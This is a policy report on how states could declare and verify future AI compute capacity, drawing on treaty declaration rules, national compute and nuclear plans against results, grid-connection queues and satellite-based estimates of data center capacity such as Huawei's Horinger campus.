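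The design of the American rule is still useful because it shows that officials could define a large cluster in a sentence or two and limit the duty to a handful of companies. A national authority with such a rule would have most of what it needed for a compute plan declaration. However, the American rule applied to companies, including their foreign branches, while a declaration by territory would have to leave out an American company's cluster in the Gulf and include a foreign company's cluster in Virginia.

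The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a duty to give advance notice that did take effect, in August 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's stated reason is that training takes planning, and a company that has set aside the computing time can tell in advance how much it will use.

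The second part of that duty matters most for the largest developers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak speed passes 10²⁵ operations in less than three days. If the two-week deadline started counting only then, the Commission might not hear about the model until almost 17 days after training began, although the developer could have told it beforehand. A small company with 1,000 of the same chips would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ operations, so it could give far more warning.

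In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission asks developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and it tolerates an error of up to 30%. A company could estimate 8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith, send no notice, and finish slightly above the threshold, after which it would have two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission can also request information from developers and classify any unreported model it finds.

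But each notice under the Act covers a model, and it need not say where the developer will train that model or how much computing capacity the company is building. Companies could double the number of data centers in Europe without having to notify the Commission under this rule. The duty applies to companies that offer their models in the EU, so it would probably not cover a model that a developer trained abroad for its own use.

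The rule that comes closest to a forecast of data centers is about electricity. In June 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which covers new customers that want 75 megawatts or more from the grid, enough for roughly 54,000 H100s. Among other things, a customer must:

- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study
- show that it controls the site
- disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw this one

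The last requirement addresses a problem that any declaration of compute plans would face. A developer that wants one data center may request a grid connection in four places and build wherever it gets power first. A government that added up the requests would declare four data centers when only one would be built. The Texas requirement covers only requests within the state, however, so a duplicate request in Ohio could still go unseen.

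The EU already collects figures that could be compared with declared compute plans. Under its energy rules, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their capacity and electricity use each year by 15 May, the same deadline as for nuclear updates. These reports cover only what exists, like the chemical treaty's reports on past activities, and data centers that serve only defence are exempt. If operators also had to report the capacity they expected to have a year later, officials could measure the forecast error each year.

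Governments learn about chip purchases mostly through export controls. An American exporter that needs a licence has to name the buyer and the destination before shipping. This gives the US government advance notice of some foreign clusters, but not of chips that American companies buy for use at home. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed that exported chips be able to confirm their location after sale, and that exporters tell the government if chips were diverted.

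### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is much easier to check if whoever made it must correct it before departing from it. Suppose a state forecasts that a plant will use no thiodiglycol next year, and in June of that year inspectors find that it has used 12 tonnes. If the forecast were the only duty, the company could say that it changed its mind in March, and nobody could prove otherwise. That excuse fails under the five-day rule, because the state should have declared the new activity before it started. Inspectors have to show only that the plant used the chemical and that no notice arrived, without working out what anyone intended the previous autumn.

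A compute agreement could use the same approach. Each state would list the campuses it expected to draw more than, say, 100 megawatts in the coming year, and would give 30 days' notice before installing chips at any other campus of that size. If a verifier found 300 megawatts of AI chips running at an undeclared site, the state would be in breach, whatever its plans had been. Modified Code 3.1 sets a similar requirement for nuclear facilities, but the duty to report begins with the decision to build, which outsiders can't easily date. Chip installation is easier to date because it leaves delivery records and causes a jump in electricity use.

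This approach gives little warning because developers build data centers so quickly that a one-year forecast would mostly list buildings already under construction. A verifier interested in capacity in 2030 would still need a longer plan, and the later years of that plan would be almost impossible to violate.

The Vienna Document suggests a compromise. A state could declare individual sites for the first year, expected megawatts by region for the next two, and a national total for the last two. Once a year it would report what developers had built and explain any large difference from its earlier figures. A state could still pass off a secret project as an ordinary change of plan, but it would have to invent a reason and keep it consistent with later declarations.

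The unit also matters, because someone has to be able to measure the outcome. Chemical plants weigh what they make and keep the records. Utilities meter electricity, so a forecast in megawatts can be checked against their readings. A forecast in operations per second is a better guide to what a developer could train, but a verifier would need to know which chips were installed to check it. It is probably best to ask for megawatts for every year, and for the type and number of chips only at sites that will open soon.

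It is much harder to say whether governments would agree to any of this. States agreed to provide detailed forecasts for chemicals whose misuse they had banned, and those chemicals are a small part of most companies' business. Data centers are among AI companies' largest investments, and advance notice of them would be valuable to competitors. The United States dropped a much milder requirement, under which companies would have reported only to their own government, before any company had filed a report. This is the most direct evidence available, and it is discouraging, although it was one administration's choice in early 2025 and a treaty that also bound its rivals would offer the United States something in return.

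| Rule | Horizon | Unit | Detail | Updates | Check | Public evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2.a.(x) of the Additional Protocol | 10 years | None fixed | "General plans" that authorities have approved | Yearly | IAEA's questions and comparison with other information | Almost none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Next calendar year | Kilograms or tonnes | Each site, plant and chemical, with dates and purpose | At least 5 days before an added activity | Report on the past year; inspections above a threshold | None; figures on punctuality only |
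| Vienna Document 2011, defence planning | Up to 5 years | Money, with a general description of forces | Falls with distance | Yearly | Other states' questions; explanation of differences from past budgets | None; figures on submission only |
| US proposal of 2024 (never in force) | 6 months | Operations, and operations per second | Large training runs and clusters | Quarterly | Written questions from the Commerce Department | None |
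| EU AI Act | From when the developer knows | Total training operations | One model | Within 2 weeks | Commission's requests for information and its own classification | None |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Until connection | Megawatts | One site, and similar requests in Texas | With each request | Utility's study, and later its meter | None yet |

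## National computing and nuclear plans compared with what was built

Governments publish plans for computing capacity and nuclear power, and some of the target dates have passed, so those plans can be compared with results. Since about 2010, countries have mostly built less nuclear capacity than they planned. The computing record is much shorter, but several of its largest totals exceeded the plans.

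This record can show how well governments predict. It is weak evidence of how they would fill in a confidential, binding form, because a ministry writes a public strategy partly to attract investment and faces no penalty if the strategy is wrong.

### Six national plans read as declarations

On the IAEA's form, a useful entry gives an amount, a date and a place. For AI compute, a verifier would also want to know who is building and whether anyone has approved the project. Few published plans have all of these:

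| Plan | Amount | Date | Location | Builder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2026 | 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing | 2030 | No sites | Not named | Ministry's five-year plan |
| US federal land, 2025 | No total | Operation by end of 2027 | Four sites | Private companies | Sites chosen, projects left to companies |
| EU, 2025 | At least triple its data center capacity | 2030 to 2032 | No sites | Mostly companies | Commission's policy |
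| UK, 2025 | At least 6 GW suitable for AI | 2030 | Some zones | Mostly companies | Government forecast |
| India, 2024 | At least 10,000 AI chips | Within five years | No sites | Private cloud companies | Approved by cabinet, with a budget |
| United Arab Emirates, 2025 | 5 GW | First 0.2 GW in 2026 | One campus in Abu Dhabi | G42, with American partners | Announced jointly with the United States |

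China gives the most exact total. Its plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for growth from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030. (One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s.) The plan also calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips, but doesn't give their locations or owners. An earlier plan by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other bodies, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), gave more detail about location. It named eight hub regions, such as the Yangtze River Delta and Inner Mongolia, and called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where data centers were less than half full.

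China's new plan calls for much more AI computing with little more investment, and a verifier would want to know how. Investment in information infrastructure rises from 3.7 trillion yuan in 2021–2025 to 3.8 trillion in 2026–2030, but China plans to add 8,210 EFLOPS in the second period, after adding at most 1,590 in the first. Each yuan would have to buy about five times as much AI computing as before. That could easily happen, since chips improve quickly and phone companies may spend less on 5G. Part of the money could also come from other builders, since the investment figure covers only telecoms operators and larger internet companies.

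The American plan for federal land, by contrast, lists sites but gives no total. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy selected Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River for AI data centers and power plants. It had considered 16 sites and wanted private firms to do the building, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*. The department originally aimed to start construction by the end of 2025. By that October, however, it had only asked companies for proposals at three of the sites, and had not yet done so at Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

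In July 2026, the government announced a power and AI partnership in Paducah, western Kentucky. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimates that it will create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Those numbers suggest a large project, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating its size in megawatts.

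Approval doesn't guarantee money either. President Trump backs the Genesis Mission, his programme for using AI in scientific research, and the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports billions of dollars in partnerships with companies. But a year after the launch, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026), the programme's director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more money. If the United States declared every computer the programme wanted, an analyst would need to know which ones Congress had paid for.

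The European Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025 would at least triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. Tripling requires growth of about 25% a year over five years, or 17% over seven. The Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

In its compute roadmap of July 2025, the British government forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of data centers suitable for AI by 2030, which companies would mostly build. It also promises to increase public computing for researchers twentyfold, to 420 "AI exaflops". The government has far more control over whether it meets the promise than over whether companies meet the forecast, so a declaration form should have separate columns for what a state will build and what it expects others to build.

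India's cabinet approved its programme in March 2024, with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The Emirates' plan is the closest to the IAEA's fictional power station at Calorica, because it has a size, a place, a builder and a first date. But the campus needs American chips, and the United States controls their export, so the date depends partly on a government that would not be making the declaration.

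### Why the totals are hard to compare

A verifier who wanted to add up these plans would first have to put them in one unit. Suppose it chose gigawatts and started with China's 9,800 EFLOPS. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performs about 300 PFLOPS (0.3 EFLOPS) at 16-bit precision and draws about 560 kilowatts. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 performs about 180 PFLOPS and draws about 145 kilowatts. So the target would need:

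- **with Huawei's system:** 9,800 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 32,700 systems, drawing about 18 gigawatts
- **with Nvidia's system:** 9,800 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 54,400 systems, drawing about 8 gigawatts

Both figures leave out cooling. The two systems date from 2025, and newer chips would use less power. China's target could require a little more power than Britain's 6 gigawatts or three times as much, depending on whose chips China installs.

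Chips calculate faster when they store numbers with fewer digits, so operations per second are not a fixed unit. An H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second at 16-bit precision, using its AI circuits, as it does in ordinary 32-bit calculations. It is twice as fast again at 8 bits, and Nvidia also advertises double the 8-bit figure for calculations that skip certain zeros.

Britain's public total uses this last figure. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips and provides about 21 AI exaflops by the British count, but only about 5.4 at 16 bits without the shortcut. If the government counts its promised 420 AI exaflops the same way, they are worth about 108 of China's EFLOPS. China's target would then be close to 90 times Britain's public one, compared with 23 times using the headline numbers.

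### China's targets for 2023 to 2025

MIIT's 2023 plan set yearly targets for total computing capacity and for the share that would be AI computing. Multiplying the two gives a yearly target for AI computing capacity.

| End of year | Total: target | Total: reported | AI: target | AI: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 220 EFLOPS | 230 | 55 | – |
| 2024 | 260 EFLOPS | 280 | 78 | 90 |
| 2025 | 300 EFLOPS | – | 105 | 1,590, in a different unit |

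China beat its targets for total computing power by 5% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. The targets were accurate forecasts, though the government set the 2023 target less than three months before the year ended. The 2023 result comes from China's State Council (2024), and the 2024 results come from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025).

The National Data Administration's official report on digital development for 2024, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), counts the 280 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives AI capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, at 16-bit precision. Comparing the two AI figures without accounting for the change in precision would suggest that China had expanded its AI computing almost eighteenfold in a year.

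China almost certainly met the 2025 target anyway. AI capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). It was therefore about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025, and must have doubled in the second half of that year. China needed only 20 more EFLOPS at 32 bits in 2025. It began the year with 90 for AI, so a doubling would have added at least 90, unless the mix of chips had changed a great deal.

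The target was therefore accurate for two years and then far too low. The 2030 target could also prove too low. China needs to increase its capacity by 44% a year from the end of 2025 to reach 9,800 EFLOPS, and capacity grew 37% in the first half of 2026 alone. At that pace, China would pass the target in late 2028 and have about 38,000 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, nearly four times the plan. Chip supply or electricity may well slow growth before then. But because officials write such targets as minimums, they don't give a verifier worried about too much AI compute the upper estimate it needs.

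The total also depends on what officials count. *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, gives two totals for 2023. It finds 230 EFLOPS by counting data centers and other computing facilities, and 435 EFLOPS by counting the servers that manufacturers had shipped over about six years. Two-thirds of the second total, or about 290 EFLOPS, was for AI, while the official count by facility shows only 90 EFLOPS of AI computing a year later. A state near a limit would have an obvious reason to prefer counting by facility, because it gives the lower total.

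Outsiders have struggled for years to interpret such figures. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* estimated that the roughly 100 EFLOPS China wanted to add by 2025 would cost about $30 billion at the cost per EFLOPS of El Capitan, an American supercomputer. It concluded that China must be measuring EFLOPS differently from supercomputer specialists. Specialists usually measure at 64-bit precision, so the Chinese totals most likely use lower precision.

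The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares an official Chinese figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit results, and it ranks them by their performance in 64-bit arithmetic, so most of the gap could exist without any concealment.

A verifier can't tell from even a correct total how much of the capacity is available for a large training run. China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and Gao's report, and 52 six months later. The ministry also puts the utilization rate of computing facilities nationwide at 71.4%, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), but that figure includes ordinary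 data centers. The number of large clusters is probably more useful, because a developer can't easily train a frontier model across thousands of small machine rooms.

### Nuclear targets after ten years

Three official nuclear plans offer a longer test:

| Plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2012 | 58 GW operating by the end of 2020 | About 50 GW |
| India, 2014 | About 17 GW by 2024 | About 8 GW |
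| Britain, 2011 | New power stations at up to eight sites by the end of 2025 | None open; two under construction |

Counting only new capacity makes the shortfalls larger, because a state's existing reactors make its forecast of total capacity look more accurate. China had about 12.5 gigawatts in 2012, so it planned to add 45.5 and added 37.5, or 82% of the planned addition. India had about 5.8 gigawatts when its new plan began, including a reactor that was just starting up. It planned to add roughly 11 and added about 2.4, a little over a fifth.

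The causes are mostly well known. China suspended approvals for a time after the 2011 Fukushima accident and approved hardly any new reactors between 2016 and 2018. Its first reactors of two foreign designs also ran years late. In India, a strict liability law discouraged foreign suppliers, and domestic projects were slow.

A lack of money held back Britain's nuclear plans. Toshiba gave up its project beside Sellafield in 2018, and Hitachi suspended its own at Wylfa in 2019 after spending about £2 billion. The French company EDF started building at Hinkley Point, but it now expects the first reactor around 2030 instead of 2025.

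The British plan was much more accurate about locations. Construction has started at two sites, Hinkley Point and Sizewell, and both were on the list of eight. An analyst watching only those eight sites by satellite would have seen every large nuclear construction project in the country. Watching listed sites would work less well for data centers, because developers can build them almost anywhere with enough electricity, while a reactor needs cooling water and a site that regulators will accept.

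Plans to reduce capacity can also fail. In 2015 France passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of its electricity to half by 2025. It later postponed the goal and then dropped it, and in 2025 reactors still supplied about two-thirds. Under an agreement limiting AI compute, a change of government could just as easily undo a state's declared plan to close some of its data centers.

Countries built less nuclear capacity than they had planned, while China built more computing capacity than it had planned, but the two results are not directly comparable. The computing targets were set about two years ahead and the nuclear targets eight to fourteen. Reactors also take so long to build that a country that falls behind has little chance of catching up, whereas developers can respond to higher demand for AI within a year or two. A verifier should therefore not assume from the nuclear results that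 states will always build less than they declare.

### Whose plans determine the total

Most of the money is in companies' budgets. In late January and early February 2025, three American companies told investors how much they expected to spend that year on buildings and equipment:

| Company | Forecast for 2025 | Spent in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $75 billion | $91 billion |
| Amazon | About $100 billion | About $130 billion |
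| Meta | $60–65 billion | $72 billion |

The three companies together spent nearly a quarter more than they had forecast, although they were forecasting less than a year ahead and controlled their own budgets. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and none of the three figures covers only AI. Still, the error is relevant to national compute plans, because companies would have to supply the numbers for them.

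Companies also corrected their forecasts quickly. Alphabet raised its forecast in July and again in October, because listed companies report to investors every quarter. If a government had asked Alphabet for a figure in February and sent it to a verifier in May, the declaration would have been out of date by July. Annual updates would probably be too slow for AI compute.

Government budgets are small compared with these sums. The EU's fund for gigafactories is €20 billion, to be spent over several years, while Amazon alone spent several times as much in 2025. India's five-year budget would have covered about three and a half days of Amazon's spending. Companies mostly decide how much to build, but governments can influence where. *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) describes the American methods, which include opening federal land and pushing for grid reforms.

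China has more control because its state-owned phone companies are large builders and officials can steer the rest, but it still relies heavily on private firms. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud computing over three years, and by September it was planning to spend more. The AI total in MIIT's official five-year plan is partly a guess about what companies like Alibaba will do.

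India passed its target without building much itself. The government wanted at least 10,000 chips and by late 2025 had signed up about 38,000 by asking cloud companies to offer theirs to Indian researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. Some of those chips would have been in India anyway, and companies had only offered to provide others if customers wanted them. Because this kind of plan is for access to chips, a verifier who read it as a construction plan would overestimate how much new capacity the programme had created.

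Companies' larger announcements are less reliable than their annual budgets. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners said their Stargate project would invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years, but they did not have most of that money, so the figure was closer to an ambition than a firm plan. For a verifier, the project's site in Abilene, Texas, was worth declaring from the start because construction had already begun. The first computers there were running by September.

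### Requests for electricity that nobody will use

Governments that don't want to rely on company announcements can look at requests for grid connections. These are more concrete, since each includes a site and a number of megawatts, but they add up to far more than will be built. By the end of 2025, large customers had asked the operator of the main Texas grid for more than 200 gigawatts, mostly for data centers, while the grid's record demand was about 85 gigawatts.

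A place in the queue is valuable and often cheap. Some developers submit duplicate requests, which Texas now requires them to disclose. Some applicants have neither a customer nor chips and hope to sell the site once it has a connection.

A rule change in Ohio gives a rough idea of how many data center requests for power are serious. In July 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began to require new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less. Requests then fell by more than half, from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the missing 17 gigawatts may have been serious projects that developers moved to states with easier terms.

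Real projects overstate their needs as well. When the Texas operator checked data centers that had already connected, they were drawing on average about half of what they had requested. Some were still filling up with machines, and most had left themselves a margin. If one applied both discounts to Ohio's original 30 gigawatts, the result would be about 6.5:

30 × (13 ÷ 30) × 0.5 = 6.5

This is only an illustration, because the two discounts come from different states. But it shows that a government that adds up the forms its utilities have received could honestly declare more than four times the capacity it ends up with.

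The EU's gigafactory plan was also oversubscribed. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites and at least 3 million chips, but it planned at most five gigafactories, or about 500,000 chips. All 60 sites were real proposals in some sense, but a verifier working from a declaration that listed them all would have visited more than 50 sites where a gigafactory might never be built.

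A compute agreement could reduce this problem by counting a project only after its developer had paid a large deposit or ordered transformers. The list would be shorter and more reliable, but it would give less warning, because a developer might reach that stage only a year or so before the chips arrive.

### Telling error from deception

There is no good evidence that any of these governments meant to deceive. They had little reason to, since they were publishing goals they were proud of. If anything, a ministry that wants investors has a reason to exaggerate its plans. Under an agreement that limited AI compute, a state that wanted more than its share would have a reason to understate them. China's habit of exceeding its computing targets is therefore poor evidence of what it would declare to a verifier.

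The cases suggest that when a state sincerely intends to carry out a plan but fails, the failure tends to leave evidence that the state did not produce for the verifier. Hitachi's accounts show a £2 billion write-off, a loss no company would take to make a false plan look sincere. EDF reported the delays at Hinkley Point to its investors. When a project falls short for lack of power, a utility can usually confirm it.

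Britain's plan for a supercomputer in Edinburgh changed twice. In October 2023 the government chose the city for a machine costing about £800 million. A new government cancelled it in August 2024, after the university had built a hall for it, then revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A verifier comparing Britain's declarations with satellite images in early 2025 would have found a large, empty computer hall that was no longer in any plan. This would have looked suspicious, even though the press had widely reported the reason.

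Building more than planned is harder to judge. If developers install 30% more than a state declared, demand may have risen suddenly, or the state may have known about the extra capacity all along. Public accounts help distinguish the two for companies like Alphabet, whose investors heard about the increase as it happened. Much less evidence would be available for a private company that publishes no accounts or for a military project.

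If Britain declared 6 gigawatts and developers exceeded this by a quarter, roughly the error that the three American companies made, the extra 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million H100s. A verifier with only the plan could not tell whether the excess was an honest error or an attempt to hide the chips.

China's new five-year plan includes a mid-term review and a final evaluation. If MIIT publishes them and states the precision and counting method, they would allow a much better test of a national compute plan than the one for 2025.

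## What outsiders can learn about future data centers without a declaration

Outsiders can already identify many of the large AI data centers that will open in the next two or three years, especially in the United States. The research group Epoch AI does this by combining satellite images with permits and company statements, as its *Methodology* explains. The group estimates that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A compute plan declaration would have to give a verifier more information than such a search can.

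The capacity missing from the database may not be secret. Coverage rose from 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, to 44% by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It probably rose because the researchers kept searching, not because companies became more open. An intelligence agency with better satellites could presumably find more.

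### Evidence from before construction

A request for a grid connection is often the earliest sign of a project. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* reports that a large American connection took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more. The wait is about eight years in London and about ten in Amsterdam, according to figures from the property firm JLL in Archdesk's *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026*. A long queue gives a verifier plenty of warning, but much of the power that developers request goes unused. Some developers avoid the queue by building their own power plants, as Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes.

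Equipment orders are firmer evidence, since the buyer usually pays a deposit. Most manufacturers need two to four years to deliver a large transformer, according to Electrical Contractor. But they seldom name their customers publicly, so a verifier would need the manufacturers' help to identify buyers. Gas turbine makers tell investors how much they have sold for delivery years ahead, but those totals cover power plants of every kind.

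Land records and permits show where a project will be. In October 2026, DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* found that 17 of the 35 were data center campuses. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application often gives their number and size, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Generator capacity is a rough guide to a site's power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need at full load.

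Company filings show how much money is available. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 22 gigawatts. Filings can also reveal leases a company has signed for buildings not yet built, but they rarely name the site.

Chip production limits what a whole country can build, and high-bandwidth memory is a scarce component of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A verifier could use such a forecast to judge two years ahead whether a Chinese plan was feasible. However, the forecast does not cover all Chinese computing, because Chinese companies also use foreign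 chips.

Satellites can record a construction site once builders clear the land. Free low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, weather permitting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt.

| Evidence | Typical warning | What it gives | Main weakness |
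|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Four years or more in the US | Place and megawatts | Developers abandon many requests |
| Transformer order | Two to four years before delivery | Size of equipment | Rarely public |
| Land records and permits | Usually before construction | Place, owner, sometimes layout | Differ between countries and towns |
| Cleared land | One to 3.6 years before a gigawatt | Place and progress | Purpose may be unclear |
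| Cooling equipment | Often months before operation | Approximate power capacity | Doesn't reveal the chips |
| Chip supply forecast | Two years or more | A ceiling for a company or country | No locations |
| Company filings | About a year for budgets, longer for leases | Money | Rarely name the site |

### From cooling fans to computing capacity

A large AI data center can look like a warehouse from above, but warehouses don't have rows of cooling units and backup generators, with a substation nearby. The cooling units are the most useful of these features because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. An analyst can work from the equipment to the chips:

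- IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- total facility power = IT power × an allowance for cooling and other losses, typically 1.2 to 1.4
- number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate the capacity of a cooling unit. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to almost exactly the same figure.

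The model isn't always so accurate. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure is usually between about 70 and 140. The researchers tuned the model partly on the cases they used to check it, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. When they applied the wrong cooling model to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

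Outsiders can make better estimates by combining several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. But careful analysts still disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI found Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ranked it fourth.

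It is harder to tell what is inside a building. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. A finished building with no chips could therefore count as a working data center for a while. *Where Are All the Data Centers*, from the critical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites unnamed sources who say that one completed building at Abilene contained hardly any equipment, which outsiders couldn't confirm or rule out from a picture of the roof.

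### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Outsiders can follow construction in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces a campus in Inner Mongolia from bare ground to operation:

| Date | Stage | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Builders start clearing land | 0 |
| June 2025 | First AI building operating | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Second building operating | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Third building operating | 170 MW |
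| December 2026 | Fourth building (projection) | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | Fifth building (projection) | 351 MW |

The first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, and the campus took 34 months to reach 170 megawatts. The researchers used coloured streaks on the cooling fans as one sign that buildings were running. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured trace in the image.

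The projection for 2028 is based on a building that was already under construction in August 2026. Earlier buildings at Horinger had taken about two years from the start of the shell to near-full operation, and a similar one at another Huawei campus had taken about 550 days, so Epoch AI averaged the two. For the building due in December, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement that it had passed a completion step, which shows that public records can be useful even for Chinese sites.

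Estimating the computing capacity required more guesswork. Epoch AI estimates it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the chips could do as many operations per second as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That figure assumes about 76% of the rack space is in use, which is the reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the estimate would be about 107,000.

The type of chip matters even more. According to Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 5.6 times the IT power of Horinger but nearly 14 times the computing capacity, because Horinger uses Huawei chips, which are much less efficient.

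*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes Horinger as one of the largest data centers in China by AI capacity. At 16-bit precision it performs roughly 80 EFLOPS, less than 4% of the 2,185 EFLOPS that China reported for June 2026. To confirm the national total site by site, an outsider would need to find at least 26 more campuses of this size, or many more smaller ones.

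### How well outsiders predict the next year

In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that five American sites would each reach one gigawatt of total facility power in 2026. The group's figures from late November 2026 are for IT power, and total power is usually 20% to 50% higher, so it is possible to check roughly how the projections turned out:

| Site | IT power | Implied total | Reached 1 GW? |
|---|---|---|---|
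| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,240–1,560 MW | Yes |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,140–1,420 MW | Yes |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 990–1,240 MW | Probably |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 760–950 MW | Not yet |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Below 473 MW | Below 710 MW | Not yet |

Prometheus wasn't among the five largest sites that Epoch AI lists, the smallest of which had 473 megawatts. Some of the gap may come from revised estimates rather than delays. Still, outsiders seem to have been wrong about two of five sites, even though all five were famous, already under construction and less than a year from the projected date.

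Developers' own schedules can be less reliable. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman that would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared these statements with images and found that the builders hadn't finished the foundations in early April. The steel was only nearing completion in August. By then Khazna had moved its target for the first phase to December 2026, which FAS considers much more realistic.

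The images also showed construction yards at Ajman in May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement. But an analyst who saw two fenced yards next to a power station could hardly have known that a data center was coming.

Adding up announcements also gives a poor forecast. *Data Center Construction Trends*, by SynMax, a company that sells construction data, counted nearly 600 projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, that were supposed to open in 2026. SynMax now expects about 200 to open, totaling 10 gigawatts. A government that copied developers' opening dates into its declaration would therefore give a verifier worse information than satellite images would.

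### How small a site outsiders could find

Studies mostly agree that how easily outsiders can find an undeclared data center depends heavily on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody was trying to hide them. Below that size, data centers look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. The study covers only specialised AI chips and technical feasibility, not whether governments would permit the necessary monitoring.

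The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from one test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data center above that size in the sample and missed the four smaller ones. But recognising a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one large building in a thousand, it would raise a thousand false alarms in a country with a million such buildings. FAS is more cautious and thinks even finding very large sites may not be feasible without some idea of where to look.

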